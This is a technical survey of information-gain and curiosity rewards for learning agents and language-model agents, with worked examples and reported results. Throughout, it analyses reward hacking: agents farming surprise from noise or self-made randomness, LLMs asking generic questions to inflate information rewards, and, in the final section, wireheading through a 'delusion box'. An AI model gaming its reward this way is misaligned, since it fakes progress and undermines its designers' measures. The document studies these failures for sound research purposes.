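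Houthooft and colleagues describe curiosity-driven exploration as maximizing a sum of this kind. If θ has finitely many possible values, the entropy that remains can't be negative, so the total can't exceed H(θ), the entropy of the agent's prior. An agent that considers 1,024 worlds equally likely can expect to gain at most 10 bits, however long it explores. The formula requires exact updating because expected Bayesian surprise then equals the expected fall in entropy. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) derives this equality.

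This limit is an average over the outcomes the agent considers possible. An agent that gives a hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a prior entropy of 0.011 bits, but it gains about 10 bits if it learns that the hypothesis is true. The information gained about a continuous unknown, such as the bias of a coin, has no upper limit, but a million flips should yield only about 6.5 nats.

An agent can still collect far more reward than this if it is rewarded for observing random outcomes as if it had learned from them, if it can create new unknowns, or if it forgets what it has learned.

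### Reward for chance

An agent rewarded for surprise can collect reward forever by flipping a coin, or by pressing a button that switches a television to one of 16 channels at random. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents whose only reward was their error in predicting features of the next observation. These agents outscored an agent acting at random in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on the features. The researchers saw no noisy TV problem in the games, so they built a test for it.

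The test took place in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned 1 unit of task reward when it reached the goal. Agents with task reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also had the prediction-error bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel. This slowed learning drastically, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

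One of the two sets of features in this test was meant to filter out noise. A network learned these features by predicting the agent's action from the observations before and after it, so they should leave out anything the agent can't affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this fails when the agent has a remote control, because the TV's picture then depends on the agent's action and the features include the picture.

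Randomness can distract an agent even when there is no television in its environment. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave an agent a prediction-error bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary. It averaged 400 points, while an agent without a bonus averaged 2,497.

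The same paper introduced random network distillation (RND), which averaged 8,152 points. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a set of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The agent's reward is the prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar observations. The correct prediction depends only on the observation, so a television with 16 fixed pictures soon stops being rewarding. Static that never repeats is harder to handle because every picture is new.

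### Rewarding progress instead

Hou and colleagues designed Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM) to reward a fall in the log error of a model's predictions, so that random changes in the error bring no reward on average. A second network estimates the previous model's log error, and the reward is this estimate minus the current model's log error. Suppose the squared error on a noisy screen is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, and training can't change this. The second network learns to predict the average log error, −1.61, so the reward is 0.69 when the error is 0.1 and −0.69 when it is 0.4, which averages zero.

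A simpler design would save the old model and compare its error directly with the new model's. Hou and colleagues prove that a comparison with any single old model can give a negative reward even when the information gain is positive. Their second network avoids this by estimating an average.

In the handwritten-digit test that Pathak and colleagues had used, LPM's reward for both the predictable and the random transition fell to zero after about 150 steps. AMA, the method from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, subtracts its estimate of the error due to chance from the total prediction error. Its rewards for the two transitions differed until they reached zero after about 400 steps. EDT, which rewards an agent for getting far from the states it has already visited, continued to give a higher reward for the random transition.

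The researchers also tested exploration without task reward in a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states. Without noise, EDT did best and covered 1,276 states, slightly more than LPM. With noise, LPM did best, covering 1,434 states when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph.

A version of Mountain Car shows more clearly the possible downside of resistance to noise. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could also take an action that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

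| Basis of the reward | Cells visited without noise (%) | Cells visited with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement of an ensemble | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Distance from earlier states (EDT) | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Error in imitating a random network (RND) | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error minus expected noise (AMA) | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Prediction error in features the agent can affect | 90.9 | 12.8 |

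LPM lost the least coverage when noise was added, but three of the other methods explored more without noise. In the noisy version, LPM's lead over the ensemble was small compared with the variation between LPM's five runs.

In Atari games, the researchers added two idle actions that replaced the screen with a random photograph. LPM had the highest score in four of six comparisons. In Space Invaders, this noise reduced LPM's score by only 3.9%, while the method that did best without noise fell to a score of zero.

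### Making new things to find out

An agent that ignores chance can still earn a reward for information it created itself. Throwing a die creates an unknown, which the agent resolves by reading the die. Belikov points out that if the reward covers the hidden state of the world, each throw of a fair die yields ln 6, or 1.79 nats, of information gain, since the agent does learn which face is up. The entropy limit doesn't prevent this, because every throw adds another 1.79 nats to what there is to know.

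A shuffled deck of 52 cards does the same on a larger scale, because it can be in any of 52! orders. Shuffling and reading it yields about 226 bits. Suppose an agent has time either to do this or to run the perfect test of the two boxes, which is worth 4 units. With a bonus of η units per bit, the agent chooses the deck once η exceeds about 0.018, compared with a threshold of 1.97 for the drawer.

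A designer can prevent this by rewarding only information about the world's laws. If the agent initially considers every possible bias of the die equally likely, the first throw yields 0.342 nats of information about the bias. After 600 throws that landed equally often on each face, the next throw yields only 0.004 nats. But the prize's location in the two-box example is also a hidden state rather than a law, so an agent with this reward would get no reward for running the perfect test.

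Another remedy is to penalize the agent for the uncertainty it creates. If the reward is the net decrease in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the current state, throwing the die earns −1.79 nats and reading it earns 1.79, for a total of zero. But this reward also gives the agent a reason to avoid any action that makes the world less predictable, even a useful one.

Belikov describes similar behaviour with other rewards. Empowerment rewards an agent for how much its actions can influence what it later observes. A robot can earn this reward by writing random symbols in a notebook, and two agents can earn it by exchanging arbitrary messages. A language model that chooses its own questions might likewise ask ones with many possible answers. Belikov calls such behaviour "camping on a toy" and doubts that any change to the agent will prevent it. Belikov instead proposes making actions use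 up energy, so that an agent has to leave the toy to find food. The doubt seems too pessimistic for the die, since either of the two changes to the reward would remove the incentive.

Agents with limited computing power can also create unknowns for themselves. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, recall an objection to Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress, which pays an agent for finding shorter descriptions of its past observations. Suppose a short program has generated a million digits from a secret starting number, or seed. The digits look random to an agent that can't work out the seed, so the agent has to store them all. If it then reads the seed, it can replace the digits with the program and the seed, and earn an enormous reward for learning one number.

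### Old facts that earn a reward again

The entropy limit also assumes that the agent remembers what it has learned. Each time the agent forgot the symbol in the drawer, it could open the drawer again and gain another 3 bits. Neural networks are prone to forgetting, because training on new data can make them worse at what they learned earlier.

Rewarding learning progress doesn't solve the problem. Suppose practice in one room reduces the model's squared error there from 0.4 to 0.1, which earns the agent 1.39 units. After the agent leaves, the error in that room rises back to 0.4 while the model trains on other rooms. The agent isn't penalized for the increase because it isn't there when it happens. The agent can then return and earn another 1.39 units as the model relearns the room.

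Experiments on random network distillation offer some indirect evidence. Burda and colleagues found that rare events still produced small spikes in the bonus after the agent had experienced them several times. Once agents had collected all the task reward they could reliably get, they kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. The researchers suggest that such dangerous situations are rare in the agent's past experience because they are hard to reach. The network may have forgotten these situations or never had enough examples to learn them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show that forgetting was the cause.

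Feature drift can have a similar effect. In many systems, the dynamics model predicts features that a network is still learning, so the features change during training. A model that predicted the old features well can then make new errors in a familiar place. Burda and colleagues identify this drift as a source of instability and recommend features that stay fixed, but they don't measure how much reward agents collect because of it.

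Delayed updates, like VIME's, can also reward a learner many times for the same fact within a training round. An exact learner that started with a uniform prior on a coin's bias and updated only after a round of 5,000 flips would collect a reward of 965 nats for that round. If it updated after every flip, it would expect to collect about 3.8 nats.

### An alarm that may never ring

Even if an agent updates exactly, forgets nothing and plans perfectly, maximizing an information reward may not lead it to the most informative behaviour. Viteri and colleagues study this with a machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the machine starts, the agent chooses one of two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and its display then goes blank. In play mode, the machine doesn't reveal this, but its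 display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and random colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, and it can hear the alarm in either mode.

Blackwell's idea of garbling can be extended to compare policies, or ways of acting. One policy is at least as informative as another if someone with a long enough record of its actions and observations could, by adding randomness, imitate the record the other policy would have produced. The imitation must be as accurate as desired in every possible world. The first policy is strictly more informative if the second policy's record could not be used to imitate the first's in the same way.

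Inspecting is strictly more informative than playing. The display follows a known rule, so someone with an inspecting agent's record can imitate it by flipping coins. But a playing agent's record isn't enough to reproduce the answer about the alarm, because a silence of any length fits both a world where the alarm never rings and one where it rings later. Any method of guessing must be wrong at least half the time in at least one of those worlds.

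For rewards that depend on beliefs, Viteri and colleagues assume that the alarm has a 1/2 probability of never ringing, a 1/4 probability of ringing at the first opportunity, a 1/8 probability of ringing at the next, and so on.

| What the reward measures | What the best policies do |
|---|---|
| Rarity of the observation | Play, if the agent counts at least 64 steps |
| Surprise | Play, for every discount factor below 1 |
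| Empowerment | Play, for every discount factor below 1 |
| Information gain | Inspect, for every discount factor below 1 |
| Squared change in beliefs | Inspect, for every discount factor below 1 |

An agent that maximizes surprise plays because each new colour is a coin flip and gives it 1 bit of surprise, while the blank display gives it none. Making the agent more patient doesn't change this, since the coin flips never stop. An agent that maximizes empowerment plays because it can control the digits.

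The reward for rarity is a count-based bonus. Caron and colleagues note that such a bonus can be interpreted as information gain for an agent that models how often its observations occur. Here, the agent learns nothing about the alarm from the frequencies on the display.

Information gain leads the agent to inspect because the answer arrives early:

| Point in time | Expected total gain if inspecting (bits) | Expected total gain if playing (bits) |
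|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 |
| After one chance to ring | 1.5 | 0.811 |
| After two | 1.75 | 1.299 |
| After three | 1.875 | 1.592 |
| In the limit | 2 | 2 |

Both totals approach 2 bits, the entropy of the prior, so an agent that maximizes the undiscounted total is indifferent between inspecting and playing, even though inspecting is strictly more informative.

How much this matters depends on how much one trusts the prior. After ten silent opportunities, a playing agent assigns a probability of only about 0.1% to a later alarm, so by its own beliefs it has lost very little by not inspecting. Viteri and colleagues use a stricter standard that requires the imitation to work in every possible world, including those the agent considers very unlikely.

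### Three bits in stages or four at once

In another example from the same paper, an agent is in one of 16 equally likely worlds, one for each possible result of four coin flips. It can see all four results at once, or see three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The table compares the total rewards without discounting.

| What the reward measures | Four results at once | Three results in stages |
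|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change in beliefs | 0.938 | 0.438 |
| Absolute change in beliefs | 1.875 | 3 |
| Squared change in the square roots of beliefs | 1.5 | 1.757 |

The last two measures come from *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), a paper on idealized agents that seek only knowledge. Agents that maximize either measure choose the three results, both without discounting and with any discount factor of at least 0.9. In the alarm environment, these agents inspect.

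If the reward is the total absolute change in probability, the agent earns more by learning the results in stages than all at once. When it learns one result, eight worlds lose all their probability, a total of 1/2, and the other eight gain the same amount. The change is therefore 1 unit, and three results in stages bring 3 units. When the agent learns everything at once, 15 worlds lose a total of 15/16 and the true one gains 15/16, which makes 1.875 units. A single update can never bring more than 2 units.

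Splitting the evidence brings no such advantage when the reward is information gain, because the expected total reward doesn't depend on the path the beliefs take. The same is true when the reward is the squared change in beliefs, with the sum of the squared probabilities in place of the entropy.

### When information gain selects the most informative policies

Viteri and colleagues prove that a strictly more informative policy always has a higher total expected information gain, provided that there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, the agent gives every world a positive prior probability, and the total is undiscounted. If any available policies are at least as informative as every other, they are exactly the policies that maximize this total. The theorem also holds for the squared change in beliefs and any other reward whose expected total is the average increase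 in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs.

A strictly more informative policy must have a higher total information gain. Suppose policy A is at least as informative as policy B, so B's record is like A's record with noise added. If the noise removes very little information, someone can reconstruct A's record from B's with a small error, averaged over the prior. A small average error also limits the error in each world. For example, if the least likely world has probability 0.01, an average error of 0.0001 means an error of at most 0.01 in any single world. If both policies had the same total information gain, these errors could be made as small as desired, so B would be as informative as A.

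This argument fails for the alarm because there are infinitely many possible delays and their probabilities approach zero. The average error can then be tiny even if the error in a very unlikely world is large.

Discounting can also make the guarantee fail. Suppose one policy reveals 3 bits immediately, and another reveals the same 3 bits plus a fourth, all after three steps. With γ = 0.9, the slower policy's discounted information gain is 4 × 0.9³, or 2.916 bits, so an agent that maximizes discounted information gain chooses the less informative policy.

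Sometimes no policy is the most informative. For example, if an agent can read only one of two unknown bits, neither choice provides all the information the other would. In such cases, the theorem rules out only policies that are strictly less informative than an available alternative. It also applies only to policies that maximize the reward exactly, and doesn't show that training would find them.

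Viteri and colleagues construct a different score that is higher for one policy than another whenever the first is strictly more informative, even with infinitely many possible worlds. It measures how accurately a policy's record can be used to imitate the records of other policies. But they prove that, in some environments with only two possible worlds, no algorithm can calculate such a score for every computable policy.

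The researchers tested simplified versions on 22 small problems with four or eight worlds, where the agent acted for three steps. They measured how well each policy's record could imitate four-step records in the worst case. Policies chosen to minimize the average imitation error did better than policies chosen for squared change in beliefs on 18 problems, tied on two and did worse on two. In an earlier test with fewer records to imitate, they never did better, and the researchers don't claim a general advantage.

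## Rewarding only information that bears on the task

An agent rewarded for every bit of information opens the drawer because learning the symbol on the card counts as much as learning the location of the prize. A designer can remove this incentive by rewarding only information about what the agent needs to know, but then has to specify what that is. In a bandit problem, the agent needs to know only which action is best.

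### Bits about the best action

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, turned this idea into a rule. The expected regret of an action, Δ, is the reward the agent expects to lose on this step by not taking the best action. The information gain, g, is the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about which action is best. Information-directed sampling takes the action with the lowest value of

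Δ² / g

Sometimes a random choice between two actions has a lower ratio than either action alone. The agent then makes that random choice, and Δ and g are averages over the two actions.

Suppose one of eight arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. A ninth action gives 1/2 if the first arm is the good one, 1/4 if the second is, 1/6 if the third is, and so on. It is never the best action, but its reward reveals which arm is good. The agent can also open a drawer that holds an unrelated card.

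| Action | Expected reward | Δ | g (bits) | Δ²/g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the eight arms | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.544 | 1.41 |
| Revealing action | 0.170 | 0.830 | 3 | 0.23 |
| Drawer | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

The agent takes the revealing action once, then pulls the good arm forever, and loses 0.83 units on average. An agent that uses Thompson sampling never takes the revealing action, because that action can't be the best one. It tries the arms one by one and loses 3.5 units on average.

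Which information is counted also matters. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, a website chooses which products to show a customer, who picks the one they like most. The reward is 1 if the pick is the customer's favourite of all the products, 1/2 if it is their second choice, and so on. Showing every product is always best, so information-directed sampling does that. An agent with a bonus for information about the customer's whole ranking would hide known favourites to see what the customer picks next. With 100 products and a bonus of 0.2 units per nat, hiding the favourite loses 0.5 units of task reward but earns a bonus of 0.92 units.

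Information about which action is best can be useful even when a single observation has no VOI. Suppose one arm succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either three quarters or one quarter of the time. If the agent gives the higher rate a probability of at most 1/4, one success can't make the second arm look better than the first. The knowledge gradient, a rule that values an observation by how much it improves the next choice, therefore never tries the second arm, however many pulls remain. A success would still be evidence about which arm is best, so information-directed sampling eventually tries the second arm.

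The rule doesn't depend on how much time is left. Take a known arm that gives 0.6 and an unknown arm that has a 5% chance of always giving 1 and otherwise always gives 0. The known arm has an expected regret of 0.02 and yields no information, while the unknown arm has an expected regret of 0.57 and yields 0.286 bits. The lowest ratio comes from pulling the unknown arm with probability 0.02/0.55, or about 3.6%, at each step. With 1,000 pulls left, the agent should try the unknown arm at once, but it first pulls the known arm about 26 times on average, adding 0.53 units of expected regret. With one pull left, it should never try the unknown arm, but it still does so 3.6% of the time.

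Because regret is part of the ratio, the rule responds to how much reward is at stake. If the unknown arm could give at most 0.61 instead of 1, a pull would still yield 0.286 bits of information, but the probability of pulling it would drop to about 0.09%.

Russo and Van Roy prove that if rewards vary by at most 1 unit, the expected total regret over T steps is at most

√(½ × number of actions × H × T)

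where H is the entropy, in nats, of the agent's initial beliefs about which action is best. With ten actions that are equally likely to be best, the agent loses at most 339 units in 10,000 steps. Unknown facts that have no bearing on the best action don't raise this limit. In simulations of standard bandit problems, information-directed sampling also had lower regret than Thompson sampling.

### Learning which facts matter

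A robot cook in a new kitchen has to find the ingredients as well as know the best action, and its designer may not be able to list every fact it will use. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) introduces DREAM, a system that learns which facts matter by training on many related problems. In a new problem, it has one episode to explore and then has to earn task reward in later episodes.

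Many earlier systems learned to explore and to perform the task at the same time, from task reward alone. The best policy under that reward explores the right amount, but training often fails to find it. For example, a robot learning to make a meal gets no reward for finding the ingredients until it can cook, and it can't learn to cook until it finds them. If it searches well but the meal fails, training makes it less likely to repeat the search.

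DREAM avoids this deadlock by using an identification number for each training problem:

1. The task policy receives a learned summary of the number, so it can learn to cook without exploring first. A limit on the information in the summary encourages training to drop anything the policy doesn't need.
2. The exploring policy learns to produce episodes that contain the same information as the summary.

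A new kitchen has no number, so the task policy relies on the exploring episode instead. If the training kitchens also had different wall colours, a kitchen's number would determine its colour, but the summary would not need to include the colour, so the exploring policy would get no reward for looking at the walls. Plan2Explore also trained separate policies for exploring and for the task, but it rewarded disagreement about any observation.

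Liu and colleagues proved that the best policies under DREAM's two objectives also earn the most task reward, given enough training problems and flexible enough policies. In experiments that included navigating a three-dimensional environment from camera images, DREAM earned 90% more reward than earlier systems. DREAM needs training problems similar enough to the new one that the same kinds of facts matter in both.

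### Searches that raise confidence in the right answer

When a language model is trained to answer questions by searching the web, the training data already contain the right answers. A common training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each question several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

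Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, therefore add a reward for each search. Their method, IGPO, rewards turn t by

log p(right answer after turn t) − log p(right answer after turn t − 1)

where p is the probability the model itself gives to the right answer, with the logarithm averaged over the answer's tokens. If a search raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is 1.39. If the next page misleads the model and the probability drops to 0.2, the reward is −0.69. Bachman and colleagues also rewarded improvement in a forecast's logarithmic score, but their forecast covered the whole image, whereas IGPO's covers only the answer.

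Finding a fact again earns no reward if the model's confidence has already risen. IGPO also subtracts the group's average gain from each reward, so a search that adds nothing gets a negative reward whenever the average gain is positive.

A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 60.2 on seven sets of questions when trained with IGPO and 51.9 with GRPO. The score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the right one, on a scale from 0 to 100. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 48.9 with IGPO and 32.3 with GRPO. When trained on the information reward alone, with no reward for the final answer, the larger model averaged 53.5 and the smaller one 34.6, slightly better than with GRPO. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models don't game the reward. The result shows that training doesn't collapse, but it doesn't show how many searches were unnecessary.

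Xie's *TIPS* uses a separate teacher model to measure how much the answer's likelihood rises, and makes the reward potential-based so that the best policy stays the same. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of exactly correct answers by 11.8% compared with PPO training.

Confidence is hard to measure partly because the right answer can be worded in several ways. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, sample 12 answers with the retrieved text and 12 without it. They group answers that imply each other, so "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as one answer. The reward is the log probability of the group with the right meaning when the model has the retrieved text, minus that group's log probability without the text.

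Hu and colleagues first considered rewarding the fall in entropy over all the groups, but this can reward a model for becoming confidently wrong. Suppose a model considers two answers equally likely, and a misleading page makes it 95% confident of the wrong one. Entropy falls by 0.49 nats, so the model would get a reward. The log probability of the right answer falls by 2.30, so the reward they chose penalizes the model.

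With a model of 3 billion parameters and the best weight on the information reward, the method answered an average of 34.6% of questions exactly right, compared with 29.9% when the weight was zero. Four other weights gave between 30.4% and 32.7%, with no consistent trend as the weight increased, so part of the best weight's lead may be due to chance.

Hu and colleagues also measured the gain from two documents that together answer a question. The question is where the band behind the album *Love Bites* formed. One document contains the band's name, Buzzcocks, and the other contains the fact that Buzzcocks formed in Bolton. The gain from both documents together was typically larger than the sum of their separate gains.

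### Questions that change the next action

A user may leave out something the agent needs, such as the date of a flight. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for asking a question when the reply changes what the agent does next. After the agent acts, the algorithm calculates the log probability of that action twice, once with the reply and once with the text "No information found" in its place. The difference, averaged over the action's tokens, is the reward for the question.

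Like VOI, this measure gives no value to a reply that doesn't affect the agent's next action. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the change is an improvement. If the agent opened the drawer and mentioned the symbol in its next message, it would earn a reward for that too.

InfoPO therefore combines this reward with task reward through a gate. The information reward has the most weight when all attempts at a task get the same score, and its weight falls towards zero as the scores spread out. Averaged over three benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.455 with InfoPO, 0.410 with the best of three other training methods, and 0.312 with the information reward alone. IGPO's information reward, by contrast, did well alone. We would expect this difference if knowing the right answer matters, but the two methods were tested on different tasks.

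An agent could game InfoPO's reward by asking broad questions that bring long replies. Kong and colleagues checked for this by labelling two kinds of message. A targeted clarification asks for at least one item on a list of task-relevant facts, such as an order number. A generic open question, such as "How can I help you today?", doesn't specify any missing fact. They looked at the 10% of turns with the highest information reward.

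| Measure | InfoPO | InfoPO without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top turns that were targeted | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Share of top turns that were generic | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average information reward, targeted | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average information reward, generic | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Targeted minus generic, with replies of similar length | 0.319 | −0.055 |
| Correlation between reward and length of reply | 0.157 | 0.352 |
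| Average number of turns | 10.4 | 13.5 |

With the gate, targeted questions earned more reward than generic ones, and reply length made little difference. Without it, generic questions earned slightly more, and conversations grew longer. Both versions calculate the information reward the same way, so the protection comes from the greater influence of task reward, not from the measure itself. Raising the maximum weight of the information reward from its usual range of 0.1–0.5 to 2 also made performance much worse.

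### When to ask at all

A question can be informative and still be unnecessary. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes a system, CIGAsk, that uses separate rewards for what an agent asks and for whether it asks. It rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the log probability of the right answer, compared with the same conversation without the reply. Suppose a user wants to know a company's "operating loss carryforward" and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. "Which period are you asking about?" scores well, while "Could you provide more context?" scores poorly because the user's reply only repeats the request.

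A frozen copy of the model calculates these probabilities, so the reward for a given reply doesn't change as the agent learns. When the researchers used the current model instead, the average score on questions about financial tables fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

The second reward uses labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear. The agent gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one.

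| Rewards added to the reward for the answer | Score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Information only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Ambiguity labels only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The information reward improved the answers, but the agent still asked about only a sixth of the ambiguous requests, partly because the reward can't reinforce questions the agent never asks. Each result comes from a single training run, and the gains depend on the simulated user. Replacing GPT-4o in that role with a 3-billion-parameter model, which often misstated what the user wanted, lowered the score to 0.677.

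### The remaining gap with VOI

A reward for bits about the right answer can still favour evidence that changes no decision, such as the 60% accurate test of the boxes. Suppose an agent is 90% confident of one of two answers, and a search will either raise this to 95%, with probability 0.8, or lower it to 70%. The search yields 0.064 bits about the answer on average. But if the agent earns 1 unit for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, it will give the same answer whatever the search finds, so the VOI is zero.

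This example assumes that the agent always gives its most likely answer. Language models in training usually pick answers at random, in proportion to the probabilities they assign. An agent that did this would be right 82% of the time without the search and 84% with it, so the extra confidence has some value. Part of the benefit of rewards like IGPO's may come from making the model's answers less random.

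These rewards also don't depend on how much is at stake, which is the problem in Tuisov's example of two guesses with different penalties. Suppose a booking agent has no idea whether a customer wants a window or an aisle seat, but is 90% sure which of two dates the customer means. If the agent is rewarded for each bit of information about the correct booking, it can expect a larger reward for asking about the seat, even if a wrong date would be far worse.

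Task reward can correct this ranking if some attempts get the date right and others don't. But if every attempt fails, the task scores are equal, so only the information reward separates the attempts. This is also when InfoPO's gate gives that reward the most weight.

A designer could instead reward each observation by how much it raises the expected task score, which would account for both decisions and stakes. But if this reward were calculated one step at a time, it would have the same flaw as the knowledge gradient. A document that names Buzzcocks but not Bolton might not improve the agent's best guess at the city, so the agent would get no reward for finding it, even though it needs the name to search for the second document.

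## Agents whose only goal is knowledge, and how they treat their own code and senses

Rewards for task-relevant information assume that someone has set a task. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent without one. Its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible, so it needs no teacher to define its rewards. AIXI, the idealized reward-maximizer, depends on such a teacher and can stop exploring too early.

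Like AIXI, the agent starts with a prior over every computable environment, giving more weight to simpler ones, and updates by Bayes' rule. If environment ν has weight w, the probability the agent gives to a history of observations, given its actions, is

ξ(history) = Σ w × ν(history)

where the sum runs over the environments. The agent also plans as AIXI does. Aslanides and colleagues describe three versions, which differ from a reward-maximizer only in their utility functions.

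Suppose the agent can press one of two buttons. The first reveals which of two equally likely environments it is in. The second shows one of 16 pictures at random, and the agent already knows the choice is random. The last two columns give the expected utility of each button.

| Version | Utility | First button | Second button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | −ξ(history) | −0.5 | −0.0625 |
| Shannon | −log₂ ξ(history) | 1 | 4 |
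| KL | Fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about its environment | 1 | 0 |

The Square and Shannon agents press the second button because both prefer improbable observations, regardless of why they are improbable. This preference does no harm if every environment the agent considers is deterministic. In that case, an observation with a probability of 1/4 rules out environments to which the agent had assigned a total probability of 3/4, so surprise and information gain are equal.

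The Square and Shannon agents can disagree even in deterministic environments. Suppose one experiment divides the possible environments into equal halves, and another has one result with probability 0.75 and 25 results with probability 0.01 each. Square prefers the first experiment, with an expected utility of −0.5 rather than −0.565, while Shannon prefers the second, which yields 1.97 bits rather than 1.

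The KL agent's utility is expected information gain, which VIME approximates. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) traces this kind of agent back to a 1995 paper by Storck and colleagues.

### What the KL agent learns

Orseau and colleagues designed the KL agent for environments that involve chance. They show that it doesn't count noise as information, avoids traps it can't escape, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. The agent also behaved as expected in several toy experiments.

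The agent avoids traps because it can't learn anything more once it is caught. How strongly it avoids them depends on how much it discounts future information. Suppose entering a sealed room yields 3 bits and nothing afterwards, while staying outside yields 1 bit per step for ten steps. An agent that doesn't discount the future stays outside. With a discount factor of 0.5, the ten bits are worth only about 2, so the agent goes in. The agent can also fall into a trap that its beliefs give it no reason to suspect.

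The KL agent keeps looking for plans that would teach it something, so it learns about actions that AIXI would leave untested. If its prior has finite entropy, the most it can expect to learn from any further plan shrinks towards zero. It must therefore come to predict the results of every available action well, because trying an action it predicted badly would teach it something. This reasoning doesn't cover actions that are no longer possible, such as opening a door that has permanently locked.

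Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe a problem with the Shannon agent. Some programs in the universal prior stop producing observations, so the probabilities of the next observation can add up to less than 1. In their example, action α gives an observation with probability 0.1, and that observation reveals which of two environments the agent is in. Action β gives an observation with probability 0.5, but that observation is the same in both environments. With these probabilities, α scores 0.432 and β scores 0.5, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 gives α a score of 1 bit and β a score of zero.

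No computer can run the ideal agent exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that if the agent plans over a finite period, policies arbitrarily close to the best are "limit computable". This means a program can produce a series of answers that approaches the right one, without indicating when it is close.

Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp combines knowledge-seeking with reward. It follows the KL agent's plan for a while whenever it could learn more than a certain threshold, which falls over time, and otherwise maximizes expected reward. On average over time, its performance approaches the best still achievable, which AIXI's may not. Leike and Hutter construct a limit-computable version with the same guarantee.

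### Knowledge-seekers in a maze

Aslanides and colleagues tested simplified versions of these agents in AIXIjs, a set of simulations that run in a web browser. The main test used a maze on a 10 × 10 grid, in which one tile gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75. The agents see only which neighbouring tiles are walls and what reward they receive, and they plan six steps ahead. The researchers scored the knowledge-seekers by how much of the maze they explored, averaged over 50 runs.

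In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) added a tile that produces random observations. The Square and Shannon agents stayed with it and didn't explore, while the KL agent explored normally.

The rewarding tile can have the same effect, because its rewards are random. In one test, the agents knew everything about the maze except where this tile was. Once they found it, its rewards were the only thing they couldn't predict, so the Square and Shannon agents stayed there. The KL agent had nothing more to learn and wandered at random, so it explored slightly more than the others.

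In another test, the agents were uncertain about every tile separately, and the KL agent explored far more than the other two. In one run, it found the rewarding tile by step 36, moved on, and had covered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. It kept learning from tiles it had already visited, because each visit improved its estimate of how likely the tile was to give a reward.

In Aslanides's test where only the tile's location was unknown, the Square and Shannon agents earned considerably more reward than the agent that was trying to maximize it. Aslanides had no good explanation for this. An agent attracted to noise can therefore appear to succeed at a task when the noise happens to come with rewards.

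The experiments support the distinction between information and noise, but they don't test the results about traps or untried actions. The Shannon agent's scores also depend on an arbitrary upper limit on utility. The planning method needs such a limit, but surprise has none, so the researchers had to choose one.

### The delusion box

An agent that can alter its own senses may be able to get high utility without affecting anything else. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, classify ways AIXI-like agents can exploit such shortcuts, which researchers call wireheading. Ring and Orseau present an influential early model, the delusion box, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. At each step, the agent gives the box a program that turns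 the real observation into the one it receives. They consider four kinds of agent, each already confident enough that such a box exists.

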